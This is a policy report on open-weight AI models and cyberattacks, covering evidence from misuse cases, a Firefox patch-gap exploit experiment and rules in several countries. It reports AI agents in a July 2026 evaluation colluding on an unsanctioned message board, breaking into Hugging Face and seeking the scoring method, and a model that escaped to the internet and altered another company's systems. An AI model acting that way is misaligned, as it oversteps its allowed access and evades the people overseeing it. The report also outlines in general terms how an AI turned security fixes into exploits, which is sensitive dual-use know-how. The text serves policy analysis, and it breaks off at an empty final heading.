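| Data | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed developers' reports on banned accounts | The model, the requests and often the user's aim | Other developers' models, and attackers hidden behind stolen accounts |
| Records kept by hosts of open-weight models | The model, the customer and possibly the requests | Self-hosted copies, and hosts that keep few records |
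| Files from attackers' own computers | The model and how the attacker reached it | Careful attackers, who leave less behind |
| Decoy servers | Attempts by anyone who finds them, including failures | Usually the model |
| Internet scans | How widely people have installed a framework | The user's purpose and the model |
| Victims' incident reports | Actual damage | Unnoticed attacks, and usually the model |

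Files from attackers' computers are probably the best correction because they can show which model was used, open or closed. In Uren's case, the security firm OALABS received a copy of the hacker's working directory from a compromised server. That case involved only closed models, while the FBI's evidence from ARTEX installations points mainly to Chinese models. The first covers one careless person and the second covers users of one framework, so neither shows the overall proportion of open to closed models. Investigators could estimate it better if they recorded the model and how the attacker accessed it each time they recovered such files, and published the totals. Hosts of open-weight models could also report on the accounts they ban, as closed developers do.

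Internet scans are better at measuring spread. ARTEX's developer took the code off GitHub, the main site for sharing software, on 8 October after reports of abuse. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, counted by address. About 90% of them first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and company security teams. The FBI's November alert gave a lower figure, just over 1,600, possibly because it covers a single point in time while the larger count runs from June to late November. Either way, removing the original did little to stop people from using copies. Copies of near-frontier weights may spread more slowly, because they are much larger and more expensive to run.

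### An experiment with unshipped Firefox fixes

The attacks that officials described relied on old weaknesses such as exposed keys. In an October 2026 experiment for Epoch AI, Ament and colleagues tested whether a downloadable model could do something much harder. They studied the patch gap, the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. Firefox, which has about 200 million users, has such a gap because its developer, Mozilla, publishes fixes in the browser's source code before shipping them.

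KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes these security fixes as ordinary improvements, without details of the flaw. This gives users some protection as long as few attackers have the time and skill to work out which changes matter. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and public information about later changes to the code. They told it only to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version. To succeed, the model had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the visitor opened the page.

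GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to the Russian-language report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). The six successes weren't fully independent, because every attack also needed the same previously unpublished flaw, which the model found afresh each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after the researchers had reported it, so the study doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 could attack every later version as easily. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, though a better model might succeed.

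The $1,000 figure also leaves out the work of setting up the experiment, and a criminal would have to attract victims to the page. But a well-organised criminal group could easily afford the computing, even for several attempts.

Closed models had already shown similar skill, but the important difference is that anyone could download GLM-5.3. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes. This success rate can't be usefully compared with GLM-5.3's, because Anthropic counted results for individual fixes, while Epoch AI let the model choose among all the fixes in a version.

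Organisations usually measure patching time from the day an update becomes available. SecurityWeek relays Anthropic's estimate that Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices. In Epoch AI's experiment, the danger began earlier, before users had an update to install. The six Firefox versions were current for 40 days in total, an average of just under a week each. An attacker who started when a fix appeared early in that week could have had a working attack days before the next version came out.

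The main remedy is for software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it to users. Epoch AI also advises against publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine.

Real attackers already move quickly after a flaw becomes public. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026*, reports attacks on two software tools, one about 20 hours after disclosure and the other just under 10, but doesn't attribute either to an AI model. The Firefox study shows that an open-weight model can create another short window for attack.

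### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. This is the best-documented break-in by AI agents, and the attackers were not open-weight models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

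Closed weights don't prevent such accidents. Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. But developers' control over their own systems helps outsiders reconstruct what happened, and METR could investigate the agents' reasoning and communication. If a criminal had run the same attack with a downloaded model, Hugging Face might have known only that someone had broken in.

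Hugging Face did use an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, in its defence after closed models' safeguards blocked its analysis of the attack. Waiting for a supplier's approval would be awkward for a company under attack, but a closed developer could have met the same need by vetting Hugging Face's security staff in advance.

### Whether openness favours defenders

According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues from the incident that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, arguing that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

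Delangue and Papadatos are partly talking about different stages of defence. Delangue's argument is strongest when one repair protects everyone, as when Mozilla fixes a flaw for all Firefox users. It is weaker when each organisation has to find its own forgotten keys and unprotected systems. A hospital could use an open-weight model to look for them, but someone would still have to run the search and make repairs without interrupting patients' care. The attacks the NCSC described mostly exploited weaknesses that each organisation has to find for itself, so the field reports favour Papadatos's position for now.

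David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, also expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defence tools aren't yet mature enough to rely on. But Chismon is comparing attackers with defenders, not open models with closed ones, and the evidence that AI helps defenders has the same limitation. Horne said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and that AI was speeding up such work. Some of the largest searches for flaws have used closed models, including Mythos Preview, so the record number of fixes can't be credited to open weights. More fixes also give attackers more to study until the updates reach users.

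To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know how many attacks open-weight models made possible and how many they prevented. Successful defence leaves even less evidence than attack, because prevented break-ins go unreported. The Hugging Face case shows that openness can help a defender in an emergency, but one case isn't enough to conclude that the benefit outweighs the harm.

### Observed harm and inferred harm

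The FBI's evidence shows that attackers use DeepSeek's models in real campaigns, and some ARTEX campaigns have done serious damage. But the evidence doesn't link specific damage to a specific open-weight model. The November alert separately describes the theft from South Korean financial institutions and the popularity of DeepSeek's models, and it doesn't identify the model the thieves used.

The added harm from free release is even harder to estimate. If no open-weight models existed, some attackers would use resold, stolen or ordinary accounts with closed developers, as the hacker in Uren's case shows they can. Others would find this too expensive or get banned. AISI found large cost differences between open-weight and closed models on simple hacking tasks, which suggests that price matters a great deal. Open-weight models are therefore more likely to have caused harm so far by increasing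 the number of attacks than by making new kinds of attack possible, as the NCSC's description also suggests.

Harm from downloadable models' most advanced abilities is still inferred from capability tests. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that in June an AISI official expected open models to match Mythos within months. By October, GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox in an experiment. The official warnings describe no comparable attack outside experiments. This is only mildly reassuring, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 just two months earlier and would have no record of a criminal running it privately. Governments that wait for a confirmed case may learn of one long after the attacks begin.

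The field reports also suggest that attackers consider more than capability when choosing a model. According to the FBI, DeepSeek's Flash models were popular as well because they cost little and readily complied with requests. A review limited to the highest-scoring models could easily miss the one that attackers use most.

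## Laws and policy documents: which reviews reach a downloadable model

No American or European rule requires developers to get government approval before publishing a model's weights. China comes closest, with a registration requirement it introduced in October 2026. Other rules require developers to test their own models or report on them. Whether those rules apply to an open-weight model depends mostly on how much computing power was used to train it. In the United States, it also depends on a document that the White House kept secret through the autumn.

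### What is known about the American framework

The June executive order is the only public part of the American review. It doesn't mention open weights or limit the review to American developers. Its only criterion for a "covered frontier model" is hacking ability, so an open-weight model could qualify under the order. The National Security Agency could test a model whose weights are already public without asking anyone.

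The order seems to assume the gradual launch of a closed model. After the government's 30 days, trusted partners get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. This early access gives little protection if the developer uploads the weights on launch day. An open-weight developer could still leave time for early access, as Z.ai did when it gave security partners access to GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights.

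The exemption for open-weight models comes from the voluntary framework that the order told agencies to write. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished it by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials discussed the framework with executives from leading AI companies. Almost everything known about its scope comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

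| Point | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| The review is voluntary, with up to 30 days' access | Text of the executive order |
| The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests | Text of the executive order |
| Only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability are covered | Unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal |
| Open-weight models are exempt | Unnamed people who spoke to the Journal and POLITICO |
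| Exempt models could face review later if their abilities jump | Unnamed people, relayed by Xinhua |
| The White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models | A PYMNTS report in mid-August |

Ramkumar, in the Journal, describes an exemption for open models made by American companies, while Dahlkamp and colleagues, in POLITICO, describe a slightly broader one for open-weight models in general. Chinese open-weight models fall outside the review in both accounts, since the Journal's sources said the review covers only American models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, and Xinhua repeated American media reports, so they add little independent confirmation.

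Even the companies that saw the framework may not know exactly what it covers. Ramkumar's sources expected developers and the White House to disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. They thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to take part, but Meta and SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models, might not.

The framework stayed secret, so outsiders could not check whether the exemption survived the summer. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. In December, the best available evidence for the exemption was four months old, and a later report was evidence against it.

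Removing the exemption alone might not change much. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models on a general index when it came out, so it would probably not meet the reported "state-of-the-art" test even if open-weight models were eligible. To bring such a model under review, officials would also have to set a fixed threshold for hacking ability, which the order allows.

The government has compulsory powers over closed models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after their release. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reports that the order came after Amazon found that researchers could get past Mythos 5's safeguards. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models and could shut off access. If the models had been open-weight, people around the world would already have had copies. American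 export regulations also generally exclude software that anyone can obtain. A January 2025 rule on exporting model weights covered only closed models, and the Commerce Department dropped it that May.

### Lobbying over open weights

The companies that campaigned for open weights in July worried more about a ban than about testing. According to Anthropic, reports suggested that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with the open letter that defended distillation. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the letter rejected a ban and that OpenAI signed it days later. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban.

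The letter makes an economic argument and a patriotic one. The version on Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* page argues that competition lowers costs and that customers who hold the weights can't be locked in to one supplier. The copy hosted by Microsoft (2026) argues that a strong open ecosystem will matter more to American leadership than any single frontier model. The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them once they are released. This loss of control is the usual reason for wanting a review before release.

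Nvidia and Microsoft profit when cheap models increase demand for chips and cloud computing, but the price evidence partly supports the argument.

The reported exemption came soon after the letter, but it's unclear whether the letter contributed to it. The administration had already ruled out mandatory licensing in June. The law firm Pillsbury noted reports that officials had edited the executive order to address industry concerns, so companies were influencing the policy well before the argument over Kimi.

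More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House in September urging it to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays a Semafor report that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the private briefings. A start-up that publishes weights may be exempt from the review, but it can't check without seeing the framework's text.

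A ban on Chinese models would do little to reduce misuse, because a criminal who had already downloaded the weights would keep using them. An American bank would obey the ban and lose a cheap model. The ban could, however, reduce the separate risk of hidden flaws in business software.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is binding and applies to any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU in the course of business, wherever the company is based. Making a model available includes giving it away or posting it for public download. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

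Under Article 53, developers of open-source models do not have to provide the documentation or the information for other companies, but they still need a copyright policy and a data summary. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and basic information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or restrict it above a certain number of users. An open-weight model with a custom licence may therefore get no exemption.

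The exemption also does not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act defines by "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, much like the reported American one. But the Act also sets a fixed threshold and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of business users.

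A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens.

Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. The original Kimi K2, which was among the best models available for download in July 2025, has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token would exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Further training on tasks after the main training run adds to the total.

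A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers often reach this point during training, so the Commission may hear of a model well before the public does. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If that argument fails, the developer must evaluate the model (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model.

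A voluntary code of practice, which Amazon signed in 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signatories send the Commission a report on a model's risks by the time they release it. The code waives the duty to protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already free to download. This exemption applies the marginal-risk argument and has the same weakness over a series of releases.

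On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Amazon, which had sales of $638 billion in 2024, the maximum would be about $19 billion. The Commission can also examine a model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Withdrawing an open-weight model would leave existing copies in use. Models on the market before August 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and the original Kimi K2, don't have to comply until August 2027.

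Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need 2.3 million hours to do that much work. At an illustrative $4 an hour, that would cost about $9 million, while removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that.

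The Commission understandably chose a high limit, because a regulator couldn't read a report on every one of the hundreds of thousands of derivatives. But computing power is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modification makes a model. Adding a narrow skill, such as exploiting browsers, may take far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

### California and New York

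California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the strictest binding American rule for near-frontier models, though it mostly requires disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. It has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, which describes publishing the weights.

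A developer must publish a report on the intended uses and limits of any new or substantially modified model of this size by the time it releases the model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments and any use of outside testers. All developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within a day if someone is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for the companies concerned.

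New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's, so New York will also rely on published frameworks and incident reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

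Neither state requires developers to use an outside tester or lets officials stop a release. The threshold of 10^26 training operations probably also excludes many open-weight models. Kimi K2 used about a thirtieth of that. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token would have to train on about 170 trillion tokens, or do an equivalent amount of later training, to reach the threshold.

The federal government has tried to limit state laws of this kind. Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in June 2026 would have set federal rules and temporarily suspended certain state AI laws. The Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. A discussion draft has no legal force, and an executive order can't repeal a state law. If Congress suspended SB 53 without replacing it, the United States would lose its main compulsory disclosure about open-weight models,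 but not a pre-release test, because SB 53 doesn't include one.

### China's rules on release

China long encouraged open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that this was a deliberate response to the country's shortage of computing power, and that it also gave Chinese chipmakers models to optimise their products for. Observers had predicted since DeepSeek's R1 that the government would eventually force developers to close their models, but Webster (2026) noted in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that the releases had continued.

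China already reviewed AI services offered to the public within the country. Developers have to document where their training data came from, plan for cases in which the model produces forbidden content, and pass safety tests covering 31 risks, according to Lawfare. These tests mostly concern the content of a model's answers, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into networks. The rules would also not cover a company that published weights without offering a service in China.

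In July 2026, the Chinese government began to consider export controls. The Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Cheung and Wang thought the government was moving towards three levels of control, under which developers could freely release models with basic abilities, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

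On 16 October, the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) calls them a potential shift in China's long embrace of open-weight models. Under Chinese law, companies can't export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the prohibited list would include core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. It would also include AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software flaws.

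The draft is more lenient towards open weights than those lists suggest. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, describes simplified licensing for open-source exports and no controls on technology that is already public. GLM-5.3's weights were already public, so the new rules couldn't apply to them, but they could apply to a successor.

Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October and must keep doing so until the ministries issue final rules. Public consultation closed on 15 November. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the account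 said AI companies could carry on commercialising their products "as usual". The speed suggests that the government isn't using registration to keep weights in China, at least for these companies, but officials might treat a model with much stronger hacking skills differently.

Foreign customers can still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs without triggering the controls. This gives Chinese developers a reason to keep a powerful model closed, since selling access to it abroad needs no export licence, while publishing its weights may need one. The reported American exemption encourages publication instead, because an American company can avoid the voluntary review by publishing the weights. Commercial considerations usually decide whether a developer releases a model, and neither incentive is likely to outweigh them. A month after the draft appeared, Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max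 closed, but it may well have done so without the draft.

### Coverage compared

The American row below describes the framework as unnamed sources reported it in August, and the Chinese export row covers the draft and the interim registration.

| Rule | Who and what it covers | What triggers it | Does anything happen before release? | Can it stop a release? | Does it reach modified copies and hosts? |
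| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US voluntary framework | Closed American models | State-of-the-art hacking ability | Government testing, for up to 30 days | No | Possibly a closed derivative; no known duties for hosts |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties | General-purpose models available in the EU | 10^25 operations, or designation | The developer notifies the Commission and assesses risk | No approval needed, but the Commission can order withdrawal | Modifiers that use over a third of the original computing; not hosts that leave the model unchanged |
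| California SB 53 | Very large models, with more duties for large companies | 10^26 operations | The developer publishes a report by the release date | No | Unclear for small modifications; not hosts |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | The developer publishes its safety framework | No | Much as in California |
| China's rules on public AI services | Services offered to the public in China | Launch of a service | Filing and content tests | Yes, for the service in China | Hosts that serve the Chinese public |
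| China's export controls | Chinese exporters of listed technology | Transfer abroad, including open release | Registration, and possibly a licence | Yes, if officials prohibit it or refuse a licence | Not once the weights are public |

### Ergo, from training to a modified copy

Suppose that Amazon has finished training Ergo but hasn't released it. Under the executive order, Amazon may ask the American government whether Ergo counts as a covered frontier model, but it doesn't have to. In Europe, if training took more than 10^25 operations, Amazon must already have notified the Commission and must assess the model's risks. If training took less, Amazon only has to prepare the copyright policy and the summary of training data, plus the technical paperwork if its acceptable-use policy means that Ergo's licence doesn't count as open-source. California's law applies if training took more than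 10^26 operations.

On 1 December, Amazon publishes the weights and opens its own service. Amazon's European duties now apply in full because people in the EU can download the model. If Ergo is above California's threshold, Amazon's report is due by that day. The reported American framework imposes no requirements, since Ergo is open and probably not state-of-the-art at hacking.

A rival cloud company then downloads Ergo and sells access to it. None of the rules on models requires this host to test Ergo, monitor customers or filter their requests. The host must follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy, but that is a licence condition, which Amazon would have to enforce. If European regulators later ordered Amazon to withdraw Ergo, they would need some other legal basis to make the rival stop.

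Next, an American security company spends $500,000 training Ergo to find and exploit software flaws. At $4 per chip per hour, this buys 125,000 chip-hours, or about 1.8 × 10^23 operations. If Ergo's original training took 10^25 operations, the modification used about 2% as much, far below the European limit of a third. The company therefore takes on no duties as the developer of a new model, even if its version is much better at hacking than the one Amazon assessed.

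California's law is less clear on this point. It counts both the original training and later changes when measuring a model, so even a slightly modified version of a very large model is above the threshold. The wording leaves open whether the company that made the small change has "trained" the whole model. If it has, and its revenue is less than $500 million, it would face only the lighter reporting duties.

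If the security company keeps the new weights private and sells access, its version is a closed American model, which the reported framework would cover if its hacking ability were state-of-the-art. If the company publishes the weights, the same model would be exempt from the American review, even though anyone could then download it.

Criminal law still applies to anyone who misuses the modified copy. The executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But prosecutors can act only after an attack, and only if investigators identify the attacker.

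### The same route for Kimi

Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October, a week after China began requiring registration. Foreign customers could use the model through the API without triggering the export rules, but Moonshot would have had to register its early November release of the weights if the model contained any of the listed technologies. It also had to meet domestic content rules to offer the chatbot to the public in China.

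According to both press accounts, the American framework didn't cover K3.1 Pro at any stage. The European rules apply to Moonshot as they do to Amazon. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there if its model is above the systemic-risk threshold. But the Commission has less leverage over a Chinese developer with few European assets, and companies in the EU could keep running the downloaded weights whatever happened to Moonshot.

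Cursor's Composer 2 is a modified copy of Kimi K2.5. By Cursor's account, its own training used about three times as much computing power as the training of K2.5. That is nine times the European limit for modifications, so Cursor would count as the developer of a new model if it offered Composer 2 in the EU. Even if K2.5 took no more computing power than K2, the total for Composer 2 would be about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, enough for the systemic-risk duties to apply.

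The European rule therefore covers a company that retrains a model on a huge scale and sells it openly. It would apply to Cursor for Composer 2, even though Moonshot's original model, K2.5, may have stayed under the threshold. China's export rules wouldn't apply to Composer 2, because K2.5 was already public and Cursor is American. The reported American framework wouldn't apply either, unless Composer 2 were among the best models at hacking.

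### Which gaps remain

Only the American framework is reported to leave out open-weight models as a class. The EU exempts them from some paperwork but not from its systemic-risk rules, California makes no distinction, and China's draft treats open release as a kind of export. The suspicion that safety reviews ignore downloadable models therefore has the most support in the United States, but the documents there are also the weakest. The American rules still matter a great deal because they are the only ones covered here that are designed to have a government test a model's hacking ability before release.

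No regime deals well with models that change after review. The EU comes closest, because its limit covers very large modifications like Cursor's. It also treats a developer's own later versions as the same model, so a company can't escape its duties by retraining its flagship and renaming it. If the GLM-5 line was above the threshold, Z.ai would have had to keep assessing the line as it improved. No regime covers cheap modifications by outsiders, and a duty to report them would be hard to enforce against someone working in private.

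The regimes differ most over models slightly behind the best. The American test would keep missing these models if its standard rises with the state of the art. Europe's computing threshold doesn't rise that way, so it will cover more near-frontier models as training runs grow. But better training methods and distillation can produce the same skills with less computing, which can keep a capable model below the threshold. California's higher threshold makes this problem worse. Both thresholds may also miss the cheap models that are popular with attackers, such as DeepSeek's Flash family, because cheap models usually take less computing to train than flagships.

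China's draft could avoid it by controlling kinds of technology, such as tools that generate malicious code, whether or not they are the best in the world. But a general-purpose model isn't obviously such a tool, so much will depend on how officials classify a model that can write malicious code along with thousands of other things.

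## Policy arguments: how downloadable models could be overseen

Writers who disagree sharply about open weights often accept that an outsider should test the most powerful models before release. They differ on what should happen to a model that fails, and on whether a government can do anything useful once people have downloaded copies.

### Reviewing open and closed models alike

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that open-weight and closed models should go through the same review. A developer would have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not it then publishes the weights. The government would ban models that fail, and Congress would eventually make the review mandatory.

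MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, it got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. A review that exempts open weights would cover version 1.1 but not version 1.2, even though Meta could switch off only version 1.1.

Reviewers can test an open-weight model without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and learn whether the model can build a working attack. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to critics who say testing is pointless because anyone can strip out the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by distilling it or training it further. That answer is weak because customers who train a closed model further do so on the developer's machines, and the developer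 can stop them.

### Enforcement through repositories and hosts

A ban also has to work after the weights are released. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that people around the world share new weights within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that attackers need somewhere to download a model and somewhere to run it. American law applies to companies that provide these services, such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A ban enforced through them would drive a dangerous model underground, and ordinary companies would avoid using the model.

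How well this works depends on the model's size. Kimi K3 needs at least eight large machines, which few criminals own, so most would have to rent them. They could run a small model without renting any. Many attackers who used the ARTEX framework also seem to have bought access from outside providers. If the provider was DeepSeek itself, an American ban wouldn't have applied to it.

A repository can keep a file from spreading by refusing the first upload, but removing it later only slows the spread, so any review would have to finish before release. A Chinese developer could still upload to a Chinese repository instead.

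Banning one file isn't enough, because compressing or retraining a model produces a different file. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat repositories and hosts as the main remaining points of control after release, and suggest identity checks and monitoring there. They also warn that restrictions on the original model often disappear when people upload derivatives. To enforce a ban, Hugging Face would need a reliable way to recognise models derived from the banned one, which would be expensive to do for millions of models with current methods.

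A law could require large hosts to verify customers who heavily use models that are good at hacking, keep records for investigators and publish the number of accounts they ban. Attackers could still run the models themselves or use a foreign host, but this would take time and money.

These duties would weaken some of the benefits of open weights. Compliance costs fall hardest on small hosts, and competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Customers would lose some privacy. A researcher studying how models misbehave might look like an attacker and lose access, as happened to Agarwal at OpenAI.

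American constitutional law may limit any system that requires permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. Courts have required narrow standards and quick judicial review in other areas where officials can block publication. A secret framework with classified tests would be hard to defend under those requirements if it became compulsory.

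### Scaling review to added risk

Giving every model the same review would waste effort on harmless ones. Tse and colleagues, who work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai, propose matching the review to a model's ability relative to the best closed models. A model that surpasses those models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at the same level would get standardised tests. One well below would get a simplified evaluation, with oversight left mainly to industry self-regulation.

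The reasoning is marginal risk: delaying a model that adds little danger costs users more than it protects anyone. But small additions accumulate over many releases, as critics of OpenAI's gpt-oss decision pointed out. Suppose that reviewers allow any release that increases the harm attackers could do with downloadable models by no more than 10%. If that harm starts at 100 and every developer uses the full allowance, then

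harm possible after n releases = 100 × 1.1ⁿ.

The last column of the table shows what happens if reviewers also refuse any release that takes the total above 150.

| Release | Harm possible afterwards | Allowed under the 10% rule? | Allowed if the total can't exceed 150? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 110 | Yes | Yes |
| 2nd | 121 | Yes | Yes |
| 3rd | 133 | Yes | Yes |
| 4th | 146 | Yes | Yes |
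| 5th | 161 | Yes | No |
| 10th | 259 | Yes | No |

Under the 10% rule alone, reviewers approve all ten models and the possible harm rises by a factor of 2.6. In practice, reviewers couldn't measure harm this precisely, which makes the problem worse because a developer can argue that the harm its model adds is within the margin of error.

Measuring a model's distance from the closed frontier has the same flaw as a review threshold that rises with the best models. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking when it built working attacks on Firefox. Tse and colleagues don't specify how far behind counts as "well below", so a reviewer could have given GLM-5.3 the lightest checks.

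Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases add up, and they recommend reviewing the thresholds periodically. They also set absolute limits, or "red lines", that should halt a release regardless of which other models are available. Because an open-weight developer can't monitor or withdraw its model, they would set lower capability limits for it than for a closed model. They want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, since one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

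An absolute limit solves the arithmetic problem only if every important developer obeys it. Suppose a developer outside the system makes the fifth release anyway, bringing the total to 161. Refusing a sixth developer permission to publish an equally capable model would then prevent almost no harm, so the marginal argument is correct for that release. The limit would be useful mainly as a warning that defenders need to prepare.

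Z.ai has an interest in these rules because it publishes near-frontier weights and would often benefit from lighter review for models that trail the closed frontier. The framework also presents Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Still, Z.ai's endorsement of halting some releases altogether is notable because it is a leading Chinese open-weight developer.

### Giving different users different access

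Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would make access depend on demonstrated safety. Most models would stay freely downloadable. Only credentialed researchers could download the weights of models above thresholds developed by safety institutes, much as only vetted people can use the records in medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

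Sharing the weights only with an approved group would close the gap between the reviewed version and the version people run, as long as the weights stay within that group. But one leak is enough to make them public. If 500 people have copies and each has an independent 0.2% chance of leaking theirs, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. Sandboxes reduce this risk because fewer people hold the weights, but they rule out some of the most useful research and don't let a hospital run the model privately.

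Vetting also favours people at well-known institutions. Özcan and colleagues accept that developers would have to pay for the access systems, and that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, leaving most of the world without them. This loss of access is the proposal's main drawback, and it would be hard to justify if an equally capable model were already free to download elsewhere.

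### Where export controls can act

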